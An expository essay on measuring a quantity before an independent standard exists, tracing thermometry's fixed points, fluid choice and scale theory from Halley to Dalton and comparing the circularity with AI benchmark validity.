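# Measuring a quantity before there is an independent standard for it: from the thermometer to AI capability

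## Why a first measuring scale seems to need the answer in advance

To measure things is to assign numbers to them by a rule, so that the numbers carry information about them. For example, we give a rod's length in metres, a room's warmth in degrees, and a pupil's command of French as a test score. People usually check an instrument against a better one. A shopkeeper tests a balance with standard weights, and a laboratory tests those weights against more carefully made ones. The first instrument for a quantity has no better one to be checked against, so whoever builds it must decide what its readings mean before anyone has independent values to compare them with. Physicists faced this problem from the seventeenth century on, when they began to measure warmth. Psychologists faced it later with the strength of sensations and with mental ability. People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI)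 systems face it now, when they want to know how capable a system is and how much better it is than the last one.

### The circle in a thermometer

A mercury thermometer is a glass bulb that opens into a thin tube. Nobody sees the temperature of the bath in which it stands; one sees the height of the mercury. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, gave the resulting difficulty the name *problem of nomic measurement* in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004), where "nomic" means "having to do with a law". NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes reduce it to four steps, which run like this for the thermometer:

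1. Someone wants the value of a quantity X, the temperature of the bath.
2. X is not open to view, so the observer infers it from something that is, the height Y of the column.
3. The inference needs a law that gives an X for every Y, written X = f(Y).
4. To test a proposed f, one needs pairs of values, each Y with the X that belongs to it. The Ys are easy to get. The Xs are what the thermometer was going to supply.

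Suppose the mercury column stands at 0 mm in melting ice, at 200 mm in boiling water and at 50 mm in a lukewarm bath. The bath's reading is a quarter of the way up, which suggests 25 degrees on a scale of 0 to 100. That is right only if mercury rises by equal amounts for equal increases in temperature. To test this, an experimenter would have to warm the bath in equal steps of temperature and check whether the column also rises in equal steps, but nobody can yet tell when two steps of temperature are equal.

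A second thermometer doesn't help, because its own f is also untested. Thermometers with different fluids disagree between the end points, with alcohol reading 44 where mercury reads 50. A theory of heat might supply f, but the evidence for a theory that involves temperature comes from thermometers.

Some circles of this sort are easy to break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes an experimenter who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether bodies expand when they get hotter. The test looks circular, since the thermometer works only if mercury expands when heated. The experimenter can avoid this by first checking the mercury thermometer against one that does not rely on thermal expansion, such as a constant-volume gas thermometer. But this requires a second instrument that people already have reason to trust, and the first makers of thermometers had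 none.

The problem mostly doesn't affect putting temperatures in order. If the column always rises when things get hotter, it sorts baths correctly whatever the exact shape of f, and you can roughly check the order by putting a hand in the water. An instrument that shows hotter and colder but has no justified numbers is a *thermoscope*. Its user can't justify saying that one difference in temperature equals another, or is twice as large.

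### What the maker of a scale decides

The philosopher Bradford Skow describes how to make a mercury centigrade scale in *Does Temperature have a Metric Structure?* (2011). The maker marks the column's height in melting ice as 0 and its height in boiling water as 100. Any other reading is 100 × d₁/d₂, where d₁ is the distance from the 0 mark to the top of the column and d₂ is the distance between the two marks. This formula is the f of the previous paragraphs, and it depends on three decisions. First, the maker chose melting and boiling as *fixed points*, which are phenomena that supposedly always occur at the same temperature. Second, the maker spaced the values between them evenly along the column of mercury. Third, the maker set the size of a degree by dividing that distance into 100 parts, though 180 would have done as well.

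Only the size of the degree is a harmless convention. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which loses no information about the temperature. In *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, Tal (2013) counts the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, or between metre and inch, among the conventions that nobody disputes.

Using the boiling point of water as a fixed point assumes that water always boils at the same temperature, which could be false. If it is false, two carefully made thermometers can disagree over their whole range. It is hard to see how to check the assumption without a thermometer.

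The problem is worse for spacing. *Critique of the Concept of Temperature*, by the Austrian physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach, gives an example that uses a gas instead of mercury. Under the usual rule, the temperature falls by one degree whenever the pressure of the gas drops by 1/273 of its value at melting ice. After 273 such steps the pressure is zero, so the scale seems to have a lowest temperature. The chemist John Dalton used a different rule, under which the temperature falls by ten degrees whenever the pressure shrinks by a factor of 1.0179. Each drop in pressure is smaller than the last, and the pressure never reaches zero, so the scale has no lowest temperature, even though the gas and the order of hot and cold are the same as under the usual rule. Mach warned against mistaking the properties of a system of symbols for properties of the things symbolised.

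The truth of any law involving temperature also depends on how the scale is spaced. On a mercury scale, mercury expands evenly by definition and alcohol is found to expand unevenly, while on an alcohol scale the reverse is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the choice of thermometric fluid nontrivial because it determines which temperature intervals count as equal.

### Scale types

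How much we can conclude from a number depends on how many of these decisions are justified. The standard vocabulary comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, who was responding to a British committee that had failed in seven years to agree on whether sensation can be measured. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed while the scale still serves its purpose. Besides the *nominal* scale, on which numbers are only labels, like those of football players, it describes three types.

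| Scale type | Permitted change to the numbers | A claim it supports | A claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal (Mohs scale of mineral hardness, 1 to 10) | Any change that keeps the order | A mineral at 7 is harder than one at 6 | The step from 6 to 7 equals the step from 2 to 3 |
| Interval (Celsius) | Multiply by a positive constant, add any constant | Going from 10 to 30 degrees is twice the change of going from 10 to 20 | Water at 60 degrees is twice as hot as water at 30 |
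| Ratio (mass in kilograms) | Multiply by a positive constant | A stone of 6 kg has twice the mass of a stone of 3 kg | A mass of 1 kg is physically special, as the number 1 is in arithmetic |

A scale supports a claim if the claim stays true under every permitted change of scale, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Baths at 30 and 60 degrees Celsius are at 86 and 140 degrees Fahrenheit, and 140 is not twice 86, so calling the second bath "twice as hot" reflects only where the Celsius scale puts its zero. Skow's example of the kilogram shows that even on a ratio scale, some of the arithmetic doesn't describe the quantity being measured.

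The same test rules out some ordinary statistics. Suppose one pair of minerals scores 1 and 9 on a hardness scale, and another scores 4 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. Replacing every number with its square root keeps the minerals in the same order, but the averages become 2 and about 2.12, so the second pair is now higher. The medians of larger collections don't switch order like this, so Stevens allowed the median on ordinal scales and, strictly speaking, reserved the mean for interval scales. He added that people routinely average ordinal scores and often get fruitful results.

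Stevens classified Celsius as an interval scale because thermometer makers mark off equal intervals of temperature by noting equal volumes of expansion. This leaves a gap in his classification, because it is in doubt whether equal expansions correspond to equal intervals of temperature. Skow is more careful, noting that the recipe for the mercury scale uses ratios of distances on a glass tube, not ratios of temperature differences. A person can therefore follow the recipe without knowing whether temperature differences have ratios.

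### Operationalism, conventionalism and realism

Philosophers and physicists have answered the circle in three main ways.

*Operationalism* is the view that the procedure for measuring a quantity fixes what the quantity is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), the physicist Percy Bridgman, who originated the view, produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every known pressure gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to devise new measures with nothing to check them against. Bridgman (1927) concluded in *The Logic of Modern Physics* that a concept is "nothing more than a set of operations". Length by measuring rod and length by the travel time of light are then strictly two concepts, and their agreement where both procedures apply is only a practical reason to use one word for both. On this view, mercury and alcohol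 thermometers also measure different quantities. Step 4 of the circle is unnecessary because f is true by definition, and an instrument can no longer give a wrong reading of its own quantity.

*Conventionalism* keeps the idea of a single quantity but holds that people choose the standard for it. For Mach, hot and cold states exist in nature, but temperature exists only through a definition that could have been different. The definition rests on three arbitrary choices: volume as the sign of the thermal state, the substance whose volume is measured, and the rule that assigns numbers to volumes. He criticized colleagues for seeking a "real" temperature behind the readings, and compared such a temperature to a Platonic Idea. The NYU notes distinguish a simple-minded conventionalism, on which any instrument will do, from a sophisticated one, on which physicists should pick the instrument that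 makes the laws of heat simplest. The mathematician Henri Poincaré held a view of time close to the sophisticated version, that people call two durations equal by whichever procedure gives the simplest description of the world.

*Realism* holds that the bath has a definite temperature whether or not anybody measures it. Since the fluids disagree, at most one of them can be right. In the eighteenth century, Johann Lambert reported doubts about whether the actual degrees of heat are proportional to the degrees of expansion, a question that makes sense only if there are actual degrees of heat. Only the realist has the problem of nomic measurement, because an operationalist or a strict conventionalist does not grant that f has a correct form to discover.

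The milder versions of these positions are compatible. One can think both that people decide which procedure counts as measuring temperature and that a well-chosen procedure measures something that already existed.

### The problem of coordination

The same circle arises wherever a theoretical term needs a procedure that gives it values, not only in instruments that depend on a hidden law. Philosophers of science call this the *problem of coordination*. Tal uses mass as an example. Testing a theory of mass requires a reliable way to measure mass, but showing that the method is reliable requires knowing how mass relates to force and motion, which is what the theory is about.

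Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of physics, worked on this problem from 1920. *Coordination and Measurement* interprets his early view as being that certain principles have to be in place before anyone can single out a physical magnitude, let alone measure it. By 1927 he was calling such principles coordinative definitions. His standard example is the statement that a measuring rod keeps its length when it is moved. No experiment can confirm this, because a force that stretched all objects alike, including the rod, could not be detected. Reichenbach concluded that the statement is a rule for using the words "equal length" and is neither true nor false.

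Bas van Fraassen revived the problem in 2008 by posing two questions. *The Problem of Coordination* (2025) applies them to temperature, asking what counts as a measurement of temperature and what temperature is. Neither question can be answered without answering the other. Van Fraassen thinks this circle looks vicious only to someone who demands a starting point without presuppositions, and that in the history of physics the two answers have improved together. Chang has a similar idea, *epistemic iteration*, in which investigators begin with an imperfect standard and use its results to correct it. Tal sides with both against Reichenbach, arguing that a stipulated definition leaves out the experiments that made physicists prefer one standard to another.

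A psychologist can ask whether a questionnaire measures what it should, or can define well-being as whatever the best-correlated questionnaires measure. Tal doubts that the physicists' back-and-forth will settle the matter for quantities such as well-being.

### Benchmarks and capability

AI evaluation is closer to the questionnaire than to the thermometer. Its main instrument is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches the correct one. The reasoning ability is a *latent variable*, a quantity that people infer from its supposed effects because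 they can't observe it directly. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) makes the same comparison with psychology, where researchers have to infer intelligence or extraversion from test answers. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures.

The same four steps apply to AI, where X is the capability and Y is the score. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) observes that researchers take a better score as evidence of more capability. This assumes at least that f rises. Whether a gain from 40% to 50% is as large an improvement as a gain from 80% to 90% depends on the shape of f, which is easy to overlook because percentages look like a scale with equal steps. To address this gap, *Position* (2025) proposes that evaluators state an explicit theory of capability, with assumptions about how particular questions draw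 on underlying skills, and treat the move from scores to capability as a statistical inference.

Mercury and alcohol thermometers space temperatures differently, but they put the baths in the same order. Benchmarks have a more basic problem, because two of them can rank the same methods in different orders. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as the "benchmark lottery", the hypothesis that small changes in the choice of tasks can substantially change how methods rank.

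A good benchmark should give more capable systems higher scores, but people know which systems are more capable largely from other benchmarks. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at six leading conferences up to 2024. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, though in 47.8% of those cases the concept has many competing definitions or no clear one. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers. Data from existing benchmarks were reused in 42.6%, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena. Only 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting, which is the closest equivalent here to checking a thermometer by putting a hand in the water. These percentages are rough, since reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

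Some writers respond much as Bridgman did. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) argues that benchmarks construct capability through their task definitions rather than revealing it directly. Perrier holds that what counts as AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales people choose.

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that developers build systems to do well on the benchmarks in use, and that success on those benchmarks eventually becomes what people mean by the capability. Thermometry has no such loop, because physicists' preference for mercury does not change the temperature of a bath. Kalaitzidis separates this loop from data contamination, where test questions leak into a system's training data, and from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people aim at it. Goodhart's law assumes that the thing being measured stays the same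 while the measure drifts away from it, whereas in this loop the meaning of the capability changes too. The argument rests on conceptual analysis and one worked audit, of a proposal for machines that learn autonomously. It makes the shift in meaning plausible but does not measure its size, which would require evidence of capability that does not come from benchmarks.

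## Fixing the end points of the thermometer

In *An Account of Several Experiments* (1693), the English astronomer Edmond Halley complained that makers graduated their thermometers only "by Standards kept by each particular Workman". Nobody had compared one shop's standard with another's, so a reading of 40 degrees was informative only to people who owned a thermometer of the same make. Halley granted that the instruments showed well enough when the air was warmer, cooler or the same, which means they worked as thermoscopes.

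The remedy was to find fixed points that any maker could reproduce. The NYU notes on Chang's book list 22 proposals from about 1600 to 1771. The Accademia del Cimento in Florence used the most severe winter cold and the greatest summer heat, though summer heat varies from year to year. Joachim Dalencé proposed the melting point of butter in 1688, and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* was still using the congealing point of wax in 1771, but butter and wax vary from batch to batch. Isaac Newton used the heat of blood. Around 1727 John Fowler chose the hottest water in which a person could bear to hold a hand still, which varies from person to person.

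Halley distrusted freezing points, including that of water, because he thought nobody could determine them precisely. He preferred the temperature deep underground, since Edme Mariotte had found that the grottoes under the Paris Observatory were equally warm in summer and winter. This choice ties the scale to one site unless somebody shows that other deep places have the same temperature. For the upper end, Halley proposed the boiling point of spirit of wine (alcohol), but warned that weak spirit boils at a different temperature from strong.

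### Judging constancy without a thermometer

Halley found evidence that boiling happens at a constant temperature, and he didn't need a temperature scale to do it. He filled a glass flask with mercury up into its long neck and stood it in a skillet of water over a fire. The mercury rose as the water warmed and stopped once the water boiled. Even the most violent boiling caused no further rise that he could see. When he filled a flask with water instead, its level kept rising for some time after the water in the skillet boiled, then stopped too. When he filled a flask with spirit, the spirit began to bubble on reaching a certain mark on the neck. He took the flask out, let the spirit sink, and put it back, and the spirit bubbled again at the same mark.

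Halley only had to assume that a given height of the column always corresponds to the same temperature. He didn't need to know f in the law X = f(Y). His assumption is much weaker than the assumption that the fluid expands uniformly, and it can hold for both mercury and alcohol even though the two fluids give different readings in degrees.

People had reason to believe even this much about a column of liquid because it roughly matched what they felt on their skin. A device that rose in snow and sank by the fire would have persuaded nobody. But people later came to trust the instrument over their senses in some cases. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang describes an old experiment in which someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then plunges both into a lukewarm bucket. The water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope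 gives one reading, so people came to trust it over their hands. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, gives another example. Caves are warmer in summer than in winter, contrary to how they feel, although Mariotte's grottoes were apparently deep enough to show no change either way. Chang's rule for such decisions, the principle of respect, is that a new instrument must agree with sensation well enough to be believable, and after that people may trust it over sensation in particular cases.

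A phenomenon that gives the same thermoscope reading each time can then be used to detect a faulty thermoscope. People who had kept spirit thermometers for years told Halley that the spirit gradually lost some of its power to expand. If an old spirit thermometer no longer reaches its former mark in melting snow, either snow now melts at a lower temperature or the instrument has changed. If a mercury thermoscope and a fresh spirit one still reach their earlier marks in snow, the old instrument has changed.

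Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Investigators take each new step to improve some quality they want in knowledge, such as consistency or precision. Here the stages were bodily sensation, then the thermoscope, then a numbered thermometer fixed by freezing and boiling water, and finally the same thermometer with steam in place of boiling water. Investigators first justified each new standard by the old one, then found that the two disagreed in places. Success is not guaranteed, and in the interview Chang acknowledges that an iteration can reach a dead end, as alchemy did, after which people have to start again from somewhere else.

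Halley's test could show that a phenomenon was constant only to within what the best available thermoscope could detect. He saw no difference between gentle and violent boiling, but others did. In 1701 Newton recorded that water began to boil at 33 degrees on his own scale and boiled vehemently at 34 to 34.5. The University of Cambridge's *Royal Society committee on thermometry* converts this to a spread of about 5 to 8 degrees Fahrenheit. Chang (2007), in *The Myth of the Boiling Point*, describes a thermometer from the 1750s by George Adams, instrument maker to George III, marked with two boiling points, "begins to boyle" at about 204°F and "boyles vehemently" at 212°F.

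### Water above its boiling point

Daniel Fahrenheit had already found that air pressure was one cause of variation in the boiling point. Jean-André De Luc, a physicist and businessman from Geneva, worked out that the boiling point rises by 1.59°F as the barometer goes from 29½ to 30½ inches of mercury. A thermometer maker could correct for this, although the mercury in a barometer also expands in warm weather. Halley had estimated that this effect changes the barometer reading by about a tenth of an inch either side of the mean, which at De Luc's rate is an error of only 0.16°F in the boiling point.

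De Luc then tried to establish what boiling is. He thought that in "true ebullition" the thin layer of water touching the hot surface takes up all the heat it can hold, turns to vapour and rises as bubbles. He therefore wanted to measure that layer's temperature, but no thermometer would fit inside it. Chang describes De Luc's attempts, published in 1772, in *De Luc's work on boiling* (University of Cambridge). When De Luc heated water in a metal vessel standing in hot oil, the middle of the water reached 100°C only once the oil was at 150°C or more, so the layer's temperature had to be between the two. Drops of water that he let into hot oil exploded into vapour when the oil was at about 112°C.

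He didn't quite trust the drops, and next tried to bring a whole flask of water to the temperature of the layer. He used a glass flask with a neck about a centimetre wide, to reduce heat loss at the surface, and warmed it slowly in oil. The water produced occasional large bubbles, some of which threw water out of the flask, while the thermometer reading varied between 100°C and a little over 103°C. Later it settled at 101.9°C.

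Dissolved air was another complication, because vapour collects in the air bubbles that form in warming water and makes them swell and rise before true boiling starts. To remove the air, De Luc boiled the water, sealed it in a tube while hot so that cooling left a vacuum, and shook it. This water boiled steadily only when the oil around it was at 140°C. He couldn't tell whether the water was also that hot, because inserting a thermometer let air back in. So he started again with a thermometer sealed in the flask, which he shook for four weeks. At ordinary pressure, this water reached 112.2°C and then exploded.

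That agreed nicely with the drops in oil, but it left De Luc without a usable definition. Ordinary water never reached true ebullition, and purified water did not boil in any normal way. Nineteenth-century experimenters went much further, as the University of Cambridge's *The superheating race* recounts. The main results, in degrees Celsius, were these:

| Experimenter | Water and vessel | Temperature | Boiling at the time? |
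|---|---|---|---|
| De Luc, 1772 | Ordinary water, narrow-necked glass flask | 100 to just over 103 | Yes, irregularly |
| De Luc, 1772 | Water shaken free of air | 112.2 | No, then exploded |
| Gay-Lussac, 1812 | Metal vessel | 100.000 | Yes |
| Gay-Lussac, 1812 | Glass vessel | 101.232 | Yes |
| Marcet, 1842 | Ordinary glass vessels | 100.4 to 101.25 | Yes |
| Marcet, 1842 | Glass treated with hot sulphuric acid | 103 to 104, at most over 105 | Yes, unsteadily |
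| Donny, 1846 | Airless water in a special instrument | 137 | No |
| Dufour, 1861 | Drops floating in other liquids | 178 | No |
| Krebs, 1869 | Donny's technique, improved | about 200 (estimate) | No |

Poor instruments don't explain these results. Chang repeated the simpler experiments in 2004 and 2007 and found temperature differences of 3°C between vessels, lowest in metal and highest in some ceramics. His degassed water reached 108 to 109°C before it exploded.

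People discovered this even though the 100-degree mark on their thermometers rested on the assumption that water boils at a fixed temperature. In the University of Cambridge's *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?*, Chang explains how this was possible. The extreme temperatures all occurred before boiling, and superheated water cools as soon as steady boiling starts. Ordinary conditions also prevent superheating, because well water is full of air and most pots are slightly rough or dirty. Gay-Lussac got the same effect deliberately by adding iron filings to his glass vessel, which lowered the water's temperature from 101.232 to 100.000 degrees. A maker using ordinary water in an ordinary metal pot therefore got an upper mark that was accurate to perhaps a degree or two. This is too coarse for fine work but accurate enough to reveal a departure of 12 degrees, assuming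 the scale can be extended past its upper mark.

### The Royal Society turns to steam

In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed a committee of seven men to settle how makers should fix the two points. The physicist and chemist Henry Cavendish chaired it, and De Luc, who by then lived in England, was a member. *The Report of the Committee Appointed by the Royal Society* (Heberden, Planta and colleagues, 1777) states that even the best makers placed the boiling point two or three degrees Fahrenheit higher on some thermometers than on others. When the committee tried several makers' thermometers in the same steam, the highest and lowest readings differed by 3¼ degrees.

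Differences in air pressure accounted for some of this. Makers also differed in how much they heated the mercury in the tube. Mercury expands by 1/11,500 of its volume for each degree Fahrenheit. If the bulb is in boiling water while 180 degrees' worth of the column stands out in air and is 100 degrees cooler, the thermometer reads too low by 180 × 100 / 11,500, or about 1.6 degrees. The committee could calculate this correction only with figures from existing thermometers, whose marks were in doubt. But a 3-degree mistake in a scale of 180 changes the correction by only a few hundredths of a degree, so the existing thermometers were accurate enough for the calculation.

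To keep the whole column hot, the committee used tall covered pots in which steam surrounded nearly all of the tube, and tried thermometers with the bulb under the water and with the bulb above it. With the bulb under water, the way the water boiled seldom changed the reading by more than a tenth of a degree. Readings rose by about 0.06 degrees for every extra inch of water over the bulb. They were generally higher when the fire reached the sides of a short pot, and readings from the same thermometer on the same day could differ by half a degree. In steam, the difference between fast and slow boiling never exceeded a tenth of a degree. The height of the pot made no noticeable difference, and neither did placing the bulb 3 or 21 inches below the cover. Readings averaged 0.48 degrees lower in steam than in water.

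This steadiness depended on keeping air out of the pot. A loose piece of tin plate, light enough for the steam to lift, covered the chimney. If the lid fitted badly and someone removed the plate, the thermometer readings immediately fell by several degrees.

Even in steam, readings from different days differed after correction for pressure, usually by no more than a quarter of a degree but by 0.65 degrees in the worst case. The committee wrote, "We do not at all know what this difference could be owing to". The NYU notes list three ways to defend a fixed point: remove a cause of variation, correct for it, or ignore it if it is small and nobody can explain it. The committee did all three. It used the covered pot and a table of pressure corrections, and its final rules didn't mention the daily differences.

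The committee's chief recommendation was to mark 212 degrees in steam with the barometer at 29.8 inches. That pressure has no special physical significance. A value of 29.4 would have agreed best with the average of existing thermometers, but the committee wanted one closer to the usual atmospheric pressure, so that makers would need a correction less often. The exact figure also put the new boiling point a convenient three-quarters of a degree above De Luc's on his own scale. The instructions for the lower point, melting ice, took only about a page.

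### A standard without an explanation

Cavendish and De Luc, the committee's two leading members, disagreed about why the temperature of steam should be steady. Chang quotes their exchange in the University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?*. Cavendish held that water touching steam or air turns to steam as soon as it is slightly above the boiling point, and that it gets much hotter only when it touches neither. On this view, when a bubble rises through superheated water, the water at its surface evaporates. Evaporation takes up heat and cools that water, so the steam comes out at the boiling point. De Luc objected that water and vapour are so thoroughly mixed in the pot that each must affect the other's temperature. He also asked what would stop the steam from cooling further once it had left the water. Cavendish answered that steam free of air condenses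 as soon as it gets any colder, but he had no theory to support this, and De Luc had seen vapour cool without condensing.

De Luc proposed that the committee go on with the tests and leave the causes aside, and the trials persuaded him to accept steam. A standard needs a procedure that gives the same result when other people carry it out. The committee could check this by varying the pot, the fire and the depth of water, without knowing why the result was the same. But without an explanation, nobody could say which parts of the procedure were essential, so Heberden and colleagues urged makers not to depart from the rules at all without repeated trials.

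In 1842, François Marcet provided better evidence by showing that steam from water at over 105°C was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C. Physicists also came to understand that water boils when the pressure of its vapour matches that of the air, which explains why fixing the pressure fixes the temperature of steam.

In 1880–81 the Scottish meteorologist John Aitken found that steam needs dust to condense on, a condition nobody had written down. When he let steam into a glass vessel of ordinary air, a dense white cloud formed, but when he first filtered the air through cotton wool, he got no fog. Without enough dust, steam can cool below its supposed fixed temperature and remain steam. Cavendish's principle had held because his air was dusty or possibly, Chang adds, because his pot always had a water surface in it.

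Chang remarks that people must manufacture fixed points if nature doesn't supply them. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, explains that this means arranging vessels and pressures, not deciding the matter by convention. Isaac argues that when measurements become stable and precise, the world has contributed something that human purposes can't account for. The steam point supports both claims. The committee chose the pot, the tin plate and the 29.8 inches, but it could not decide whether a thermometer would then read the same in the short pot as in the tall one.

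### What two fixed points settle

Two thermometers made by these rules both read 32°F in melting ice and 212°F in steam at the standard pressure. These shared points ended most of the confusion that Halley had complained of. They also limit the effect of one maker's error. If the upper mark is 3 degrees out, a reading near 62°F is out by only half a degree, so the old disagreements had never much troubled people who recorded the weather.

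The fixed points do not determine the spacing of the degrees between them. Alcohol thermometers differ from mercury ones in that range, and water thermometers differ far more. In the NYU table, a water thermometer reads 26°C when a mercury thermometer reads 50°C. Two thermometers that use the same fluid can also differ. The committee calculated the readings of two mercury thermometers, one with its tube always as hot as its bulb and the other with its tube always at one constant temperature. Both read 32°F and 212°F at the fixed points, but when the first reads 302°F the second reads 300°F, and when the first reads 620°F the second reads 600°F. A third fixed point, such as the melting point of a pure wax, would give all thermometers another mark in common, but someone would still have to choose the number assigned to it.

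## Choosing the thermometer's fluid: the method of mixtures and Regnault's comparability test

Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water can share both fixed points and still read 50, 44 and 26 in the same lukewarm bath. The NYU notes give these readings over the whole range, in degrees Celsius:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
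| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Water is easy to rule out. It is densest a few degrees above freezing, so as it warms from the freezing point, a water column first falls and then rises. The same height can therefore correspond to two temperatures, which means that near freezing a water thermometer fails even as a thermoscope. Mercury and alcohol don't have this fault, so choosing between them requires another test.

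### Mixing hot and cold water

De Luc looked for a bath whose temperature he could work out by arithmetic. Take a kilogram of water at 0 degrees and a kilogram at 100, and stir them together in a vessel that lets no heat escape. The hot water loses as much heat as the cold water gains. If a kilogram of water takes the same amount of heat, c, for every degree, the final temperature t satisfies

c × (100 − t) = c × (t − 0)

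and t is 50. With three kilograms of cold water to one of hot, the right-hand side becomes 3c × t and the mixture settles at 25. Other proportions give other points. The experimenter dips the rival thermometers into the mixture, and the fluid that reads nearest to the calculated value wins.

De Luc published his results in 1772. His scale had 80 degrees between the fixed points, so the midpoint was 40. The last column gives his readings converted to a 100-degree scale.

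| Fluid | Reading at the midpoint (40 expected) | On a scale of 100 (50 expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 38.6 | 48.3 |
| Olive oil | 37.8 | 47.3 |
| Camomile oil | 37.2 | 46.5 |
| Thyme oil | 37.0 | 46.3 |
| Saturated salt water | 34.9 | 43.6 |
| Alcohol | 33.7 | 42.1 |
| Water | 19.2 | 24.0 |

Mercury came closest to the calculated temperatures, and De Luc declared that nature had certainly given us this mineral "for making thermometers". But for every five degrees of calculated cooling, the mercury fell by 5.3 of its own degrees near boiling and by 4.6 near freezing. De Luc could now correct for this, since a mercury reading of 38.6 meant a real temperature of 40. Nobody was supposed to be able to get such pairs of real temperature (X) and reading (Y) without a thermometer already known to be accurate, so the method must have a hidden problem.

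De Luc assumed that water's heat capacity, the c on both sides of the equation, is constant, meaning that water takes the same heat to warm by one degree anywhere on the scale. If water instead needed a tenth more heat per degree above 50 than below, the half-and-half mixture would settle at 52.3 degrees, and a thermometer that read 50 in it would be wrong. To test the assumption, an experimenter would have to compare the heat that warms water from 10 to 20 degrees with the heat that warms it from 80 to 90. But confirming that both intervals are ten degrees requires an accurate thermometer, which is what De Luc was trying to choose.

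Adair Crawford, a physician who also tested the mercury thermometer, saw that an inaccurate thermometer could still give the expected reading. If water's heat capacity grows with temperature, the mixture is hotter than 50. If mercury also expands faster at higher temperatures, the thermometer reads too low in the middle of the scale. These two effects can cancel, so the thermometer reads exactly 50 even though the mixture is hotter.

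### Two corrections in opposite directions

Many physicists around 1800 took heat to be a fluid, *caloric*, whose particles repel one another and are attracted to matter. John Dalton followed William Irvine's version, in which a body resembles a bucket of water. The water is the caloric, its level is the temperature, and the bucket's width is the heat capacity. If a body's heat capacity falls while its caloric stays the same, its temperature rises, just as the water level would rise if the bucket narrowed.

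Dalton, in *A New System of Chemical Philosophy* (1808), used this idea against De Luc. Ice-cold and boiling water lose about a ninetieth of their volume when they mix. Dalton argued that shrinking lowers the capacity, so the mixture must come out hotter than the mean. He wrote that it was "of little use" to mix the two to find the true midpoint until somebody had settled how water's capacity changes. He also thought mercury's error was much larger than De Luc had found. The midpoint between freezing and boiling on the Fahrenheit scale is 122 degrees, and mercury read about 119 in De Luc's mixture. Dalton believed that at the true midpoint it would read only 110. He had suspected an error years earlier but, "overawed by the authority of Crawford", had suggested it was no more than 3 or 4 degrees.

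Dalton tried to avoid this circularity by using melting ice as his measure of heat. He melted 2 ounces of ice in the equivalent of 60 ounces of water, at three starting temperatures. The water fell from 212°F to 200.5, from 130 to 122, and from 50 to 45.3. He multiplied each fall by 30, because there was 30 times as much water as ice, and subtracted the heat that had warmed the melted ice. That left 176.5 units of heat for melting the ice in the hottest water, 150 in the middle case and 128 in the coldest. The same amount of ice should always need the same heat to melt, so Dalton concluded that the mercury degrees were unequal, and that seven degrees at the top of the scale represented only as much heat as five at the bottom.

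The test was ingenious, but its arithmetic magnifies small errors. An error of one degree in the final reading changes the result by 31 units, more than the 26.5-unit gap between the hottest case and the middle one. A vessel of nearly boiling water can easily lose a degree to the room while ice melts in it.

Dalton proposed a new scale on which both mercury and water expand as the square of the temperature above their freezing point or point of greatest density. The laws for steam pressure, the expansion of gases and the cooling of bodies also became simple on this scale. It is the scale from Mach's example, on which the pressure of a gas never reaches zero. Simplifying four laws at once is some evidence for a choice of spacing, but only if the laws are true. Dalton held that a body's heat capacity grows in proportion to its volume, a rule that Regnault later listed as inaccurate in *Programme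 de physique sur la mesure des températures*.

In 1803, the French mineralogist René-Just Haüy reached the opposite correction to Dalton's. He used Lavoisier's version of caloric theory, in which some caloric combines with matter and only the free remainder affects a thermometer. Haüy held that the combined caloric makes a body expand. The molecules of a cold body are closer together and attract one another more strongly, so more caloric must combine with them for each degree of warming. Water would therefore need more heat to go from 0 to 50 than from 50 to 100, and the mixture would settle below 50.

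If Haüy was right, De Luc may have picked the wrong fluid. Mercury read 48.3 degrees in the mixture and alcohol read 42.1, so which was more accurate depends on the mixture's true temperature. Dalton's correction leaves mercury as the best fluid in De Luc's table but increases its error. Nobody had a measurement of water's heat capacity that could decide between Haüy and Dalton without relying on a thermometer.

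### The case for gases

Gases seemed to offer a solution. Caloric theorists supposed that the molecules of a gas are too far apart to attract one another much, so that heat alone governs its expansion. Evidence for this came in 1802, when Dalton and Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac both published findings that all gases expand by the same fraction between melting ice and boiling water. *The Expansion of Gases by Heat* (1902), which collects memoirs by Dalton, Gay-Lussac and colleagues, treats this work as a turning point because the two men recognised that a gas must be thoroughly dry for results to agree.

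If all gases behave alike, some general law probably governs them, but Chang points out that the volume of a gas could depend on temperature alone without being a linear function of it. Dalton accepted that all gases expand alike, but held that their volume grows by a constant factor for each degree, rather than by a constant amount as others held.

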